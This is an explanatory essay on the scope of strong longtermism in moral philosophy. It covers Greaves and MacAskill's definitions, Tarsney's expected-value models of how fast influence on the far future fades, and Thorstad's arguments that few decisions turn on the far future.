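# How far strong longtermism reaches in practice: the challenges of David Thorstad and Christian Tarsney

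## What strong longtermism claimed, and for which decisions, up to 2021

Strong longtermism is the thesis in moral philosophy that the most important thing about our actions is their effect on the far future. The far future here starts a century or more from now and lasts as long as there is anyone to benefit or suffer. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill gave the thesis its standard defence in a paper they circulated in 2019 and revised in 2021. Two other philosophers have tested how far it applies in practice. Christian Tarsney asks whether it holds given our poor ability to influence the far future predictably, and David Thorstad asks in how many decisions it is true. The answers to both questions depend on what longtermists had claimed, and their claims had varied.

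### The basic argument

Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) give the simplest statement of the case in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, starting with the size of the future. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, or ten million centuries. Suppose humanity has only a 0.1 percent chance of lasting that long, and that ten billion people would live in each century. Survival for the full period would mean 10¹⁷ lives, and a 0.1 percent chance of that is an expected 10¹⁴ lives, or 100 trillion. An expected value is the sum of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, so a 1 percent chance of winning £300 has an expected value of £3.

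Next comes a moral premise, that it makes no difference when a good or bad thing happens. If you could save one person from torture ten years from now, or two people a hundred years from now, and nothing else hung on the choice, you should save the two. Without this premise the argument collapses. In the 2019 version of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, imagine a constant population that lives on for ever, and then discount its well-being by 1 percent a year merely for coming later. Everything after the first century, an infinite stretch of time, now carries a little over a third of the total weight. (The draft puts it at a third of the first century's weight, which is too low. The ratio is nearer three fifths, and the point stands.)

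Even if the future is vast and matters as much as the present, it bears on our decisions only if some present action changes it in a way we can foresee, at least in expectation. The differences we make may fade so quickly that near-term effects dominate. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, call this the washing-out hypothesis and accept that it is true of some decisions. For the others, their answer relies on persistent states, which are conditions the world tends to stay in once it has entered them. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball on a windy green, which rolls about unpredictably until it drops into a hole and stays there. Human extinction is one persistent state. Rule by a superintelligent AI with bad goals might be another, since software can copy itself indefinitely. If we can raise the odds of a better persistent state rather than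 a worse one, the benefit lasts as long as the state does.

Greaves and MacAskill use antimalarial bednets as their benchmark for doing good in the near term. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They compare this with rough figures for longtermist spending. For pandemics, they assume a 1 in 22,000 risk of extinction over the next century, and that $250 billion of spending would cut that risk by a hundredth. For AI, they assume a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion would cut it by the same proportion. The results depend heavily on how many future people one expects.

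| Expected future people | Lives per $100, pandemic preparedness | Lives per $100, AI safety and policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 200 million | 1 trillion |
| 10¹⁸ (low estimate) | 200 | 1 million |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted estimate) | 0.02 | 100 |

On the two larger estimates, longtermist spending does far better than bednets. On the restricted estimate, which leaves out space settlement and digital minds, pandemic spending falls just short of bednets, further asteroid monitoring falls short by a factor of several hundred, and only spending on AI safety does better. Greaves and MacAskill concede that there is no hard quantitative evidence for the AI figure, so a reader who doubts the very large futures has to rely on the least well measured number in the paper to conclude that longtermist spending beats bednets.

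### What the thesis says exactly

A thesis about what is "most important" could be axiological, about which option is best, or deontic, about which option one ought to take. These can differ if, as many people think, morality sometimes permits us to do less than the best, or forbids the best when it would require, say, killing someone.

In the 2021 paper, axiological strong longtermism makes two claims about "the most important decision situations facing agents today": any option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and any such option brings much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future. Deontic strong longtermism is the claim that, in those same situations, one ought to choose an option that is near-best for the far future and that does much more good there than in the near future.

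All of this concerns *ex ante* value, which is the value of an option on the evidence available when choosing, however things turn out. A £2 ticket for that 1 percent chance of £300 is a good buy ex ante, even though 99 times out of 100 the buyer loses £2. Greaves and MacAskill mostly treat ex ante value as expected value, although their definition does not require it.

A short proof connects the table to the definition. Let N be the largest near-future benefit that any option offers, and let F be the largest far-future benefit obtainable without net harm in the near future. Suppose F is at least ten times N. The best option overall must be worth at least F, so an option within 10 percent of the best must be worth at least 0.9F. The near future can supply at most N of that, which is no more than 0.1F, so at least 0.8F must come from the far future. This is at least eight times N and, once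 we exclude options that do net near-term harm, at least 80 percent of the best attainable far-future benefit. The only step that needs philosophical argument is showing that F is many times N, and this has to be shown separately for each kind of decision.

Greaves and MacAskill use a premise about stakes to move from which option is best to what one ought to do. It says that one ought to choose a near-best option when an enormous amount of good is at stake, no serious moral prohibition stands in the way and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. Greaves and colleagues illustrate this with a child at a shallow pond. You may decline to wade in for her football, but you must wade in if she is drowning, because the stakes are high and your clothes are not worth much. They argue that longtermist giving resembles the drowning case. The premise requires a large gap between the best option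 and the rest, so the argument for an obligation is weaker where far-future effects make an option only slightly better than the alternatives.

### Which decisions?

The thesis is older than its name. In his doctoral dissertation at Rutgers University, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Nick Beckstead (2013) argued that "from a global perspective" what matters most in expectation is the general path along which our descendants develop over millions, billions and trillions of years. He meant priorities for the world as a whole, and he warned that a claim about what particular individuals should do would be harder to justify.

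Some of Beckstead's examples are nevertheless ordinary. Curing a child's blindness helps the child, but it also frees the parents' time and adds a productive worker, and each person this touches affects others. If these effects continue long enough, together they may matter more than the benefit to the child. Because workers in rich countries produce more and innovate more, Beckstead also found it more plausible than before that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, "other things being equal".

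The passage matters for scope because it extends far-future reasoning from extinction risk to the choice between health programmes. Thorstad cites Beckstead for this extension in *The scope of longtermism*. That reading is fair, but Beckstead made the extension tentatively. He also wrote that nobody knows how extensive or how positive such ripple effects are, and he allowed that aiming at predictable benefits to people alive today may often be the better working rule.

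In their 2019 draft, Greaves and MacAskill claimed that "in a wide class of decision situations", the best option ex ante belongs to a fairly small group of options whose effects on the very long run are best. They argued that one could often begin by ignoring all effects in the first 100 or even 1,000 years, and treat short-run effects as "little more than tie-breakers". Their main example was Shivani, a philanthropist with $10,000 who wants to improve the world as much as possible and will consider any project.

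Two further examples widened the class of decisions. Adam, a young graduate, is choosing between training as a development economist and as an AI safety researcher. The comparison that favours spending Shivani's money on AI safety plausibly favours Adam working on it too. Sophie, a grantmaker, is comparing two programmes that treat children for parasitic worms. One reaches more children per dollar, but the other operates in a country whose economy is growing at a different rate, so gains in later income compound more there and could reverse the ranking.

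Sophie's case matters most for the thesis's scope, because it applies the thesis within a single cause rather than to a choice between causes such as malaria and AI. It is also the weakest of the three. Greaves and MacAskill admit that the effects in question unfold over decades, which makes them short-run effects by their own dividing line of 100 or 1,000 years. In the draft, they say only that similar points seem likely to apply on the longer timescale.

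The Global Priorities Institute (2021), the Oxford research centre that published the paper, listed a revised definition first among the changes in the new version. "The most important decision situations" replaced "a wide class", and Greaves and MacAskill defended the thesis for three of them: a society spending money with no restriction on the cause, an individual doing the same, and an individual choosing a career. They say that strong longtermism follows even if its two clauses hold for no other decisions. They call it "possible, but far from obvious" that the thesis extends to having a child, or to government policy within a fairly narrow cause area. Sophie's kind of choice looks much closer to these undecided cases than to the three they defend.

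The revision also made the thesis stronger in one respect. The 2019 wording would be true of a decision in which the best option for the near future was also the best for the far future. Under the second clause of the 2021 definition, that is not enough, because the far-future benefits must also be much larger than the near-future ones.

There is also some doubt about whether Shivani's decision belongs in the narrower class. If $1 billion lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 percent, her $10,000 lowers it by about one in ten billion. Fanaticism means letting tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs decide a choice. Greaves and MacAskill grant that this worry is harder to dismiss for her than for a whole society, but they tentatively set it aside.

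While the academic definition was narrowing, others were applying the idea to daily life. In a series of online posts from late 2020 and early 2021, Owen Cotton-Barratt explored how longtermist ideas might guide action ["across lots of different scales"], as the series description puts it. The best known, *Everyday longtermism* (2021), gives the example of Bob, a primary school teacher who encourages his pupils to think clearly and to see themselves as moral agents. In the discussion below the post, Cotton-Barratt suggested asking about even more ordinary matters, such as the good longtermist way to go to the shops or meet a partner's parents. Thorstad interprets the position as saying that even most mundane decisions, such as what to discuss at dinner, should promote proxy goals that track far-future value.

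Cotton-Barratt did not present such actions as the most valuable things a person could do. By his "super crude" estimate, Bob's efforts would be comparable to donating only once longtermists were spending between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. He assumed that indirect effects 50 or more years out matter more in expectation than directly observable ones, which does not require an astronomically large future. The everyday version therefore covers far more decisions than the 2021 paper does, but it rests on a different and weaker claim about the future.

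### Weak longtermism, and the charge of equivocation

One can retreat from strong longtermism by keeping the word "most" but applying it to fewer decisions, or by giving up "most" altogether. The first option narrows the claim's scope, and Greaves and Tarsney later named the narrow and wide ends of the range of possible scopes in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*.

MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) takes the latter course. According to a review by Plant (2023), the book defines longtermism as the idea that positively influencing the long-term future is "a key moral priority of our time". This is weak longtermism, which holds that the long-term future is one important priority among others. MacAskill had settled on the wording by November 2021, when he added it to an earlier post, *'Longtermism'* (2019). He wrote there that strong longtermism is the view that positively influencing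 the long-term future is *the* key moral priority.

Strong longtermism differs greatly in substance from the weaker claim in MacAskill's book. Stefan Riedener notes in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation* that the book gives roughly the standard argument but omits the premise that when we can expect to affect billions or quadrillions of lives, our reasons to do so override nearly everything else. Without that premise, the book draws a weaker conclusion, which Riedener thinks may be compatible with his own objections to the strong view. Some sympathisers wanted to openly replace the strong claim with the weaker one. In *Towards a Weaker Longtermism*, David Manheim (2021) called the strong claim unnecessary and proposed giving the long-term future about the same value as the short term.

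The charge of equivocation is that longtermists advertise the strong thesis, on which the far future matters most and our priorities must change radically, but defend the weak thesis when critics press them. The weak thesis is only that the future should be among our concerns, yet longtermists are said to continue as though they had defended the strong one.

A version of the complaint appears in *The long long long run*, Democracy Journal's review of MacAskill's book. The reviewer asks what we should make of a philosopher who, out of concern for public relations, "compromises the logic of an argument in order to make it palatable" to a wider audience. That accusation is about the strength of the claim, but critics can make the same one about its scope. The introduction to the 2021 paper describes strong longtermism as a view about "our actions today", without restriction, but the formal definition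 confines it to the most important decisions.

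## Tarsney's models of how fast our influence on the future fades, 2019 to 2023

Longtermists answer the washing-out hypothesis by pointing to persistent states such as extinction. This answer works only if those states last long enough, and Tarsney tried to calculate how long that is. Tarsney (2019) asked whether the future grows faster than our ability to predict it shrinks, in a talk at the Global Priorities Institute called *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. The talk drew on a working paper that Tarsney was still revising in May 2020, and the philosophy journal *Synthese* published the final version in 2023.

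We have good reasons to doubt that we can predict the far future. In Philip Tetlock's research on political and economic forecasting, experts' accuracy fell towards chance within about five years. Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts that look more than a century ahead. Small disturbances can also grow quickly in complex systems, and history has few examples of people foreseeing the effects of their actions even centuries later.

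### What Tarsney grants, and which doubt he tests

Tarsney grants the longtermist three assumptions, which he together calls expectational utilitarianism: that we should assign a precise probability to every relevant possibility, judge acts only by the total welfare they produce, and maximise expected value. He finds this view plausible and notes that many people hold it, but he also grants it to set aside ethical objections, so that if longtermism still fails, the reason must be factual. On factual matters, he mostly picks numbers unfavourable to longtermism.

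A sceptic who accepts all this can still doubt our influence in two ways. The control challenge is that nothing we could do would substantially improve the far future, even if we knew the objective chance of every consequence of every act. The epistemic challenge is that some acts might improve it substantially, but we cannot tell them apart from useless or harmful ones. Tarsney finds the epistemic challenge much more plausible, because someone who knew all the chances could write a book of exact instructions for the world's key decision-makers, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to convince them to follow it.

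Tarsney's models contain a single set of probabilities and do not separate the two challenges. In a 2022 critique for a "red team" exercise run by Training for Good, Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry object that nothing in the model is specific to knowledge. They are right, but this makes little practical difference, because someone deciding where to give money needs to know how long an effect will probably last, whatever might end it.

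Tarsney concentrates on persistent-difference strategies, which try to put the world into a better state that will then last. The value of such a strategy depends on four factors:

- importance, or how much better the target state is than its absence;
- tractability, or how far we can raise the probability of reaching it;
- persistence, or how long the target state would last;
- complement persistence, or how long the world would have stayed in the worse state without us.

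The last factor matters because bringing about a reform now gains only fifty years if it would have happened anyway fifty years later. Tarsney's target is persistence scepticism, the view that longtermists are wrong mainly about how long the two states would last. He thinks this is the sceptic's strongest objection, because doubts about importance or tractability usually count against near-term projects as well.

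### One million dollars, spent two ways

In Tarsney's example, a foundation has $1 million to spend on either public health in poor countries or reducing existential risk, for instance through research on new pathogens. The best public health programme saves a life for about $3,000, so the money would save about 333 lives. At 30 quality-adjusted life years per life (one is a year lived in full health), that comes to about 10,000. Tarsney calls this amount of good one valon, and the grant for existential risk has to do more good than that to be the better choice.

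He estimates the effect of that grant from humanity's total labour. He thinks it safe to assume that if everyone worked only on survival for the next thousand years, the chance of surviving the period would rise by at least one percentage point. That would take about 10¹⁶ hours, of which $1 million buys 20,000, or two trillionths. He therefore estimates that the grant raises the chance of survival by two trillionths of one percentage point, or 2×10⁻¹⁴.

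Tarsney intends this figure as a lower bound, since money spent early usually achieves more than money spent later. He notes that a published estimate by Benjamin Todd implies about 10⁻⁷ for the same sum, five million times as much. However, he gets the lower bound by dividing up a guess, without evidence about any actual grant.

The far future in the models begins after those thousand years. The benefit then lasts until the first nullifying event, after which it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first millennium. A later catastrophe could wipe out the civilisation that the grant had helped to save. If humanity had instead died out, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere and taken its place. Tarsney writes r for the expected number of nullifying events of both kinds per year, and assumes that r is constant.

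### If humanity stays on Earth

With a constant rate r, the chance that no nullifying event has happened after t years is e^(−rt). In the steady state model, humanity never leaves the Solar System and goes on producing about 6 billion quality-adjusted life years annually, or 600,000 valons. The expected value (EV) of the grant is its effect on survival, times this yearly value, times the sum of those chances over all future years:

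EV = (2×10⁻¹⁴) × (6×10⁵) × ∫ e^(−rt) dt ≈ 1.2×10⁻⁸ / r valons.

The integral is roughly 1/r, the average wait for the first nullifying event. It is slightly less because Tarsney stops counting after 500 million years, when the Earth may become uninhabitable. The grant beats public health when its value exceeds 1 valon, so r must be below about 1.2×10⁻⁸, or one event in 83 million years. Tarsney calls this extremely demanding. Even before counting catastrophes, the yearly chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth may exceed this limit.

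But the result depends heavily on his cautious inputs. Suppose the grant raises the chance of survival by 10⁻¹⁰, and a future civilisation in the Solar System produces a hundred times as much value as ours does. The numerator is then 500,000 times larger, and the threshold rises to about 0.006 events per year. The most pessimistic academic estimate Tarsney knows of comes from the astronomer Martin Rees, who gives humanity even odds of surviving the century, or a risk of about 0.007 a year. So even if an Earth-bound civilisation were almost as precarious as Rees thinks ours is, the grant would still come close to matching public health.

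### If humanity settles the galaxy

In the cubic growth model, humanity starts settling other stars in a thousand years and spreads in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. After t years it occupies a sphere with a radius of 0.1t light years. Tarsney spreads the Milky Way's 200 billion stars evenly over a larger sphere around the Earth, which gives 2.2×10⁻⁵ stars per cubic light year. The number of settled stars is therefore

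(4/3)π × (0.1t)³ × 2.2×10⁻⁵ ≈ 9.2×10⁻⁸ × t³.

He assumes that an average star supports 300 million people, worth 30,000 valons a year. Multiplying by the grant's effect on survival gives about 5.5×10⁻¹⁷ × t³ valons per year, and since ∫ t³e^(−rt) dt = 6/r⁴,

EV ≈ 3.3×10⁻¹⁶ / r⁴ valons.

This exceeds 1 valon when r is below about 1.35×10⁻⁴, or one event every 7,400 years. The formula leaves out the Earth's contribution, which is negligible near the threshold. It also fails at low values of r, because after 1.3 million years the settlers have filled the galaxy and must cross much emptier space.

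The expected value depends so strongly on r because of the fourth power. If nullifying events become half as frequent, the benefit lasts twice as long on average, and the settled region has time to grow twice as far in each of three dimensions. The expected value therefore rises by a factor of sixteen, whereas doubling the grant's effect on survival would only double it.

| Nullifying events per year | Grant's value if humanity stays on Earth (valons) | Grant's value if humanity settles space (valons) |
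|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.0012 | 33,200 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.012 | 47.4 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1.19 | 449 billion |

(For the bottom right figure, the text of the article gives a number about ten times larger. The one in its table, used here, is what the stated inputs produce.)

The same arithmetic explains why the headline threshold hardly moved between versions. In 2019 and 2020, the alternative to the grant was cash transfers to very poor people, worth 3,000 quality-adjusted life years, and the threshold with space settlement was 1.82×10⁻⁴. The later version made the alternative more than three times as good, but this lowered the threshold by only a quarter. In the steady state model, where r is not raised to a power, the same change lowered the threshold from 4×10⁻⁸ to 1.2×10⁻⁸.

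r is also the hardest input to estimate. Tarsney is fairly confident that it is below 10⁻² and sees no clear reason to rule out 10⁻²⁰. He thinks, without claiming to know, that 1.35×10⁻⁴ is towards the high end of the plausible range, which favours the grant. Many longtermists expect the risk of catastrophe to fall after a dangerous period, though Thorstad disputes this. Tarsney keeps the rate constant partly for simplicity and partly because the risks that worry people most today were mostly unimaginable a century ago, so new ones may replace those we overcome. Since he applies the rate only from a thousand years from now, he can allow that the near future is unusually dangerous.

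*The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper, describes a similar effect in how societies behave. In it, extinction risk makes people who care about their descendants more impatient, so a greater danger weakens the incentive to prevent it. The paper offers an explanation of why societies neglect extinction risk, while Tarsney's model concerns what they should do. In his model, the risk that will remain a thousand years from now lowers the value of prevention today.

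New laws and changed values are comparatively easy to undo, and other people might bring them about later anyway, so r is probably higher for them than for human survival. People who are already longtermists may therefore do more good by reducing existential risk. The future that matters to their decisions may also be shorter than the usual rhetoric suggests. At r = 10⁻⁵, 99 percent of the grant's value arrives within about a million years, and Tarsney sees some reason to be a longtermist on the scale of thousands or millions of years rather than billions or trillions.

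### From single estimates to uncertainty

The verdict so far depends on the value of r, but Tarsney thinks it is a mistake to pick a single value. An expected value should average over all the possibilities, and because the payoff rises so steeply as r falls, that average can differ greatly from the payoff at a typical rate. Suppose you are certain that humanity will settle space, 99.9 percent sure that r is 10⁻³, and think there is a 0.1 percent chance that it is 10⁻⁶. The grant is worth 0.00034 valons if r is 10⁻³, but more than 47,000 valons when averaged over both possibilities.

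A full calculation would need a probability for every possible value of each input, and the result would depend on guesses about the extremes. Tarsney instead asks what minimum credence (degree of belief) a reasonable person must give to a few favourable hypotheses. He proposes at least 10⁻³ for eventual space settlement and, given settlement, at least 10⁻³ for r being 10⁻⁶ or lower. The table above puts the grant at 47.4 million valons in that case, so

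10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 47.4 million ≈ 47 valons.

The grant is now worth at least 47 times as much as public health, even if the other 99.9999 percent of probability contributes nothing. To deny that the grant is better, a sceptic who accepts the other inputs must put the chance of both settlement and such a low r below about one in 47 million, which requires a lot of confidence about civilisation in the distant future.

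Tarsney adds two more hypotheses. One is settlement at 80 percent of the speed of light or faster, to which he gives at least a 1 percent chance. The other is that our descendants surround stars with Dyson spheres, structures that capture the stars' energy, and use that energy to run simulated minds. Nick Bostrom estimated that an average star could then support 10²⁵ happy lives at a time. That is 10²¹ valons a year, but Tarsney mistakenly writes 10²⁰, which weakens the case for longtermism. If the chance of Dyson spheres is one in a million, the minimum rises above 100 billion valons.

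An anonymous referee said they might give the Dyson spheres and the high speeds a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too low for any payoff in the models to offset. Tarsney replied that the referee was overconfident, because these scenarios require only technology that looks feasible and motives we can understand. He admitted that the evidence does not settle the matter and invited readers to try their own minimum credences. The objection does not affect the figure of 47 valons, which assumes neither Dyson spheres nor high speeds.

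The figure is more open to challenge over the first thousand years. Friedman and colleagues point out that nullifying events begin only after that period, so the model assumes what a sceptic doubts most. The number 2×10⁻¹⁴ is supposed to include everything that might go wrong in the first millennium, but the labour calculation behind it examines none of those things. If the true effect were fifty times smaller, the grant would be worth slightly less than 1 valon. Tarsney accepts that someone could argue for a lower number, for example because the world is too chaotic for us to foresee effects even decades away. A longtermist could answer that 2×10⁻¹⁴ is a very low bar, and that the foundation needs only one available grant that meets it.

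### The price of relying on tiny probabilities

The grant has the higher expected value, but it will almost certainly achieve nothing. The chance that it makes the difference to survival is 2×10⁻¹⁴. The 47 valons also require the one-in-a-million combination of settlement and low r, so the joint probability is 2×10⁻²⁰. Tarsney roughly estimates that the advantage of a typical longtermist project may depend on a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Letting such tiny probabilities decide the choice is called fanaticism, and he thinks there are reasonable grounds to worry about it.

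It is hard to say at what point you should refuse such gambles. Suppose you would always accept slightly worse odds for a prize a thousand times better. A long enough chain of these trades leads from a sure, modest good to a tiny chance of an enormous one. To stop, you have to reject a trade whose odds are barely worse than those you just accepted. Tarsney notes that philosophers have not agreed on how to modify expected value reasoning to avoid the problem.

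Friedman and colleagues argue that Tarsney's framework also lacks a principled limit on fanaticism. If a stranger claims supernatural powers and promises an expected value maximiser an unimaginably large reward for their wallet, the maximiser should hand the wallet over if they give the story any real credence. Such stories would then dominate every calculation about stars. Tarsney leaves out exotic possibilities, such as a civilisation that lasts for ever, and says that including them would strengthen the expected value case and worsen the worry about fanaticism. The models therefore rely on a moderate degree of fanaticism, with no principle to explain why that degree is right.

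The worry shrinks if the grant's effect is larger than Tarsney's lower bound. With an effect of 10⁻⁷, and with settlement, low r and the other favourable assumptions each more likely than not, he thinks the relevant probability could be 10⁻⁸ or more. But if that effect is a reduction in the risk of extinction soon, the far future is no longer needed to justify the grant. Friedman and colleagues note that the seven billion people alive at the time would lose about 40 years each. That is 280 billion life years (they write 28 billion), or 28 million valons. A 10⁻⁷ reduction in the risk is therefore worth 2.8 valons to people already alive, which is enough to beat public health. Counting the far future would add much more value, but it wouldn't change the donor's choice.

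Tarsney's own theory of when we may ignore small probabilities uses stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. The theory rules out only dominated options. But we are also deeply uncertain how much value the universe contains whatever we do, and once we add this background uncertainty to both options, the one with the higher expected value often dominates. It may not dominate if its advantage depends on extremely small probabilities. In 2020 Tarsney put the threshold for utilitarians at probably no higher than 10⁻⁹, and possibly much lower. By 2023 he thought the background uncertainty was probably great enough that even an opponent of fanaticism must favour reducing existential risk when that has the higher expected value, but he said this conclusion was not very robust and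 called cases like the grant "borderline".

Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust to persistence scepticism if we maximise expected value and do not mind relying on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. On some plausible views of the world, however, the advantage of longtermist projects depends heavily on those probabilities. He therefore thinks that accepting longtermism may require either factual beliefs that are reasonable but far from certain, or a willingness to be fanatical. He judges the challenge serious, and probably important for how a utilitarian should spend money, but not fatal.

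### What Tarsney leaves untested

Tarsney's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of precise probabilities. A donor might think that the evidence supports only a range, with the grant changing the chance of survival by between −10⁻¹⁴ and +10⁻¹³. The grant is then better than public health on some probabilities in the range and worse on others, and on many theories of choice either option is permissible. Tarsney does not model this imprecision, or our unawareness of ideas and technologies that nobody has yet conceived. He suspects that longtermism may do worse in frameworks that include them, since those frameworks give less support to reasoning from very small probabilities.

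Tarsney also leaves open whether survival remains good. A large civilisation might last for millions of years while shifting between good and bad institutions, with an expected value close to zero. Tarsney doubts this, because the good and the bad would have to cancel almost exactly. That is a fair reason to doubt that the value is near zero, but it does not show that the value is positive. Friedman and colleagues object that his uncertainty calculation gives weight to enormous good futures and excludes equally enormous bad ones by assumption, although they doubt that this changes the outcome. If the expected value of survival were clearly negative, the grant would do harm. Longtermism itself could still be true, because effects on the far future would still determine what we should do.

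The last gap is that Tarsney defines longtermism as a thesis about most of our choices, or at least most of the most important ones, but tests it on one choice by one foundation that is free to spend its money on anything. He reasons that if persistent-difference strategies survive the epistemic challenge, longtermism does too, but this holds only for choices where such a strategy is an option. His list of remaining work includes applying the models to other interventions and finding out how far longtermism extends beyond existential risk.

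## Thorstad's argument that few decisions turn on the far future, from 2021

Tarsney left open how many decisions longtermism covers. In *The scope of longtermism*, David Thorstad argues that it covers few. He wrote the paper as a working paper at the Global Priorities Institute in 2021, and the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* later accepted a revised version.

### The version of longtermism that Thorstad tests

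Thorstad divides the value of each option into a short-term part and a long-term part, both measured relative to doing nothing. A swamping option is one whose expected long-term benefit is larger than the expected short-term effect, good or bad, of every available option. Swamping axiological strong longtermism is true of a decision if the best option ex ante is a swamping option and is near-best for the long-term future. Thorstad suggests that "near-best" could mean at least 90 percent of the best attainable.

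Suppose a health ministry can fund clinics that would save 100 lives soon and 5 in the far future, or research that would save 10 soon and 150 in the far future. The research is best overall, and its 150 later lives outnumber the 100 that the clinics would save soon, so swamping longtermism is true of this choice. If the research would instead save 80 lives soon and 60 later, it is still the best option both overall and for the far future, but it is no longer a swamping option because it would save fewer lives later than the clinics would save soon.

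Thorstad does not argue against this non-swamping kind of longtermism. It could be true quite often if the same policies are best for both the near and the far future, as the economist Tyler Cowen believes of economic growth. Swamping longtermism could therefore hold in few decisions while the 2019 thesis holds in many, though this is not so for the 2021 definition, which requires much larger far-future benefits. Thorstad focuses on swamping because it is the version that would overturn our ordinary choices, and because arguments for a duty to put the far future first usually need stakes that large.

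He also sets aside ex post longtermism, which concerns how things actually turn out. That view is easier to accept because even missing a bus can change who meets whom, and so who is born, though nobody can foresee these effects.

### Rapid diminution

Larger effects are usually less probable than smaller ones, and how much they add to an option's expected value depends on how quickly probability falls as size increases. If an effect a thousand times as large is only a hundred times less probable, the largest effects make up most of the expected value. If it is a million times less probable, they add very little. Thorstad calls the second pattern rapid diminution and thinks that most options follow it.

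Thorstad illustrates this with a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, with a standard deviation equal to the value of ten lives saved. The chance of a benefit worth more than fifty lives is then less than one in a million. The example is not ideal, because the good and bad halves of the curve cancel, so the expected value would be zero however wide the curve was. Thorstad gave a better example in an earlier talk, an intervention that saves 10 lives on average, with a standard deviation of 20. An outcome ten standard deviations above that average would save only 210 lives, and there is almost no chance of a larger benefit.

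Whether real actions behave like this is an empirical question, and Thorstad draws his evidence from persistence studies, in which economists look for historical events with lasting effects. American bombing devastated parts of Japan and Vietnam, but half a century later researchers found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least heavily bombed areas. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s.

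The example of the two cities is weaker than it looks. Mathers (2025) posted *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as they can. A commenter called trammell replied that a city could regain its old population and still remain ten years behind the path it would otherwise have followed. Comparisons between regions also miss the bombing's effects on a whole country or the world, and Thorstad acknowledges that the atomic bombs ended a major war.

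Other studies have found lasting effects. The plough may have changed norms about fertility and widened the division of labour between men and women. The slave trade may have lowered trust and incomes in the African regions it hit hardest, and the Catholic Church may have spread psychological traits now typical of Western societies. Thorstad replies that such findings are few, that many are disputed, and that the events mostly had short-term effects of comparable importance. The slave trade killed and enslaved millions, so even a lasting loss of trust would not make its long-term effects far outweigh its short-term ones.

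This is reasonable evidence that ordinary economic and social shocks fade. It tells us little about extinction, which nobody would survive to study.

### Washing out

Some actions could clearly change the far future a great deal, so Thorstad needs a second argument. A careless driver might kill the future founder of a world government, but might just as easily kill her chief opponent. Washing out happens when possible benefits and harms like these largely cancel out in an action's expected value.

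Thorstad begins with a popular idea in Bayesian statistics, which treats beliefs as probabilities that we update on evidence. If you know nothing about an option's long-term value, your starting probabilities, or prior, should be symmetric around zero, so that a benefit of any size is as likely as a harm of the same size. The possible benefits and harms then cancel out in the option's expected value. We usually have little evidence about effects centuries away, and weak evidence moves the prior only slightly, so most of the cancellation remains.

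He makes this precise with a model by the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson. Suppose that the prior is a normal distribution centred on zero, and that a forecast equals the true value plus a normally distributed error. After seeing the forecast, you should multiply it by

D = 1 / (1 + noise variance / prior variance),

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. If the prior has a standard deviation of 10 lives and the error has one of 100, the ratio is 10,000 / 100, or 100, and D is 1/101. A forecast that a programme will save 1,000 lives then shrinks to an estimate of about 10.

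The result depends on a prior with thin tails. That prior makes a true effect of 1,000 lives practically impossible, since it would be a hundred standard deviations from zero, so almost the whole forecast is treated as error. Under a Cauchy prior, which has a similar central width but much fatter tails, the same forecast shrinks only to about 980. D also removes the same fraction from every forecast. With the numbers above, a forecast of 100 trillion lives would still shrink only to about a trillion, so the formula reduces astronomical forecasts to small estimates only if their errors are astronomical too.

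Thorstad's argument therefore depends heavily on how unreliable long-range forecasts are. Like Tarsney, he knows of no track record for forecasts over centuries outside a few narrow scientific fields, and studies of forecasts over 20 or 30 years show mixed accuracy. Most economists and risk analysts refuse to forecast rare events that far ahead, although he notes that this may partly reflect professional caution. Overall value is also harder to predict than any one quantity. We can estimate how many malaria deaths a bednet programme will prevent, but its total value also depends on population, growth and public services. In the talk, Thorstad says that even GiveWell, a charity evaluator he regards as sympathetic to longtermism, does not try to forecast the effects of health programmes over centuries.

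### Option unawareness

Rapid diminution and washing out show at most that few *options* are swamping options. But swamping longtermism is a claim about *decisions*, and a single swamping option can be enough to make it true of a decision. This is because a swamping option will normally be the best one available, or worse only than another swamping option, however many useless alternatives there are.

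Whether swamping longtermism is true of a decision therefore depends heavily on the number of options. If one option in a million is a swamping option, a choice between ten typical options has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including one, while a choice between ten million almost certainly includes several. If every physically possible action counts as an option, swamping longtermism could be true of most decisions even though swamping options are rare.

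Thorstad thinks this counts too much. Someone chased down an alley by attackers could turn left, turn right or fight. They could also break open a weak pipe and spray the attackers with steam, but if that hasn't occurred to them, many decision theorists would say they do nothing wrong by running. Similarly, a donor might have $5,000 to spend on preventing childhood blindness. Perhaps there are seventeen children somewhere whose treatment on particular days would greatly improve the course of history. But a donor choosing between half a dozen well-known charities has no idea who they are, so on this view treating them is not one of the donor's options. In *Summary*, a short guide to the working paper, Harris concludes that longtermism might be true of most choices in theory but false of most choices people actually make.

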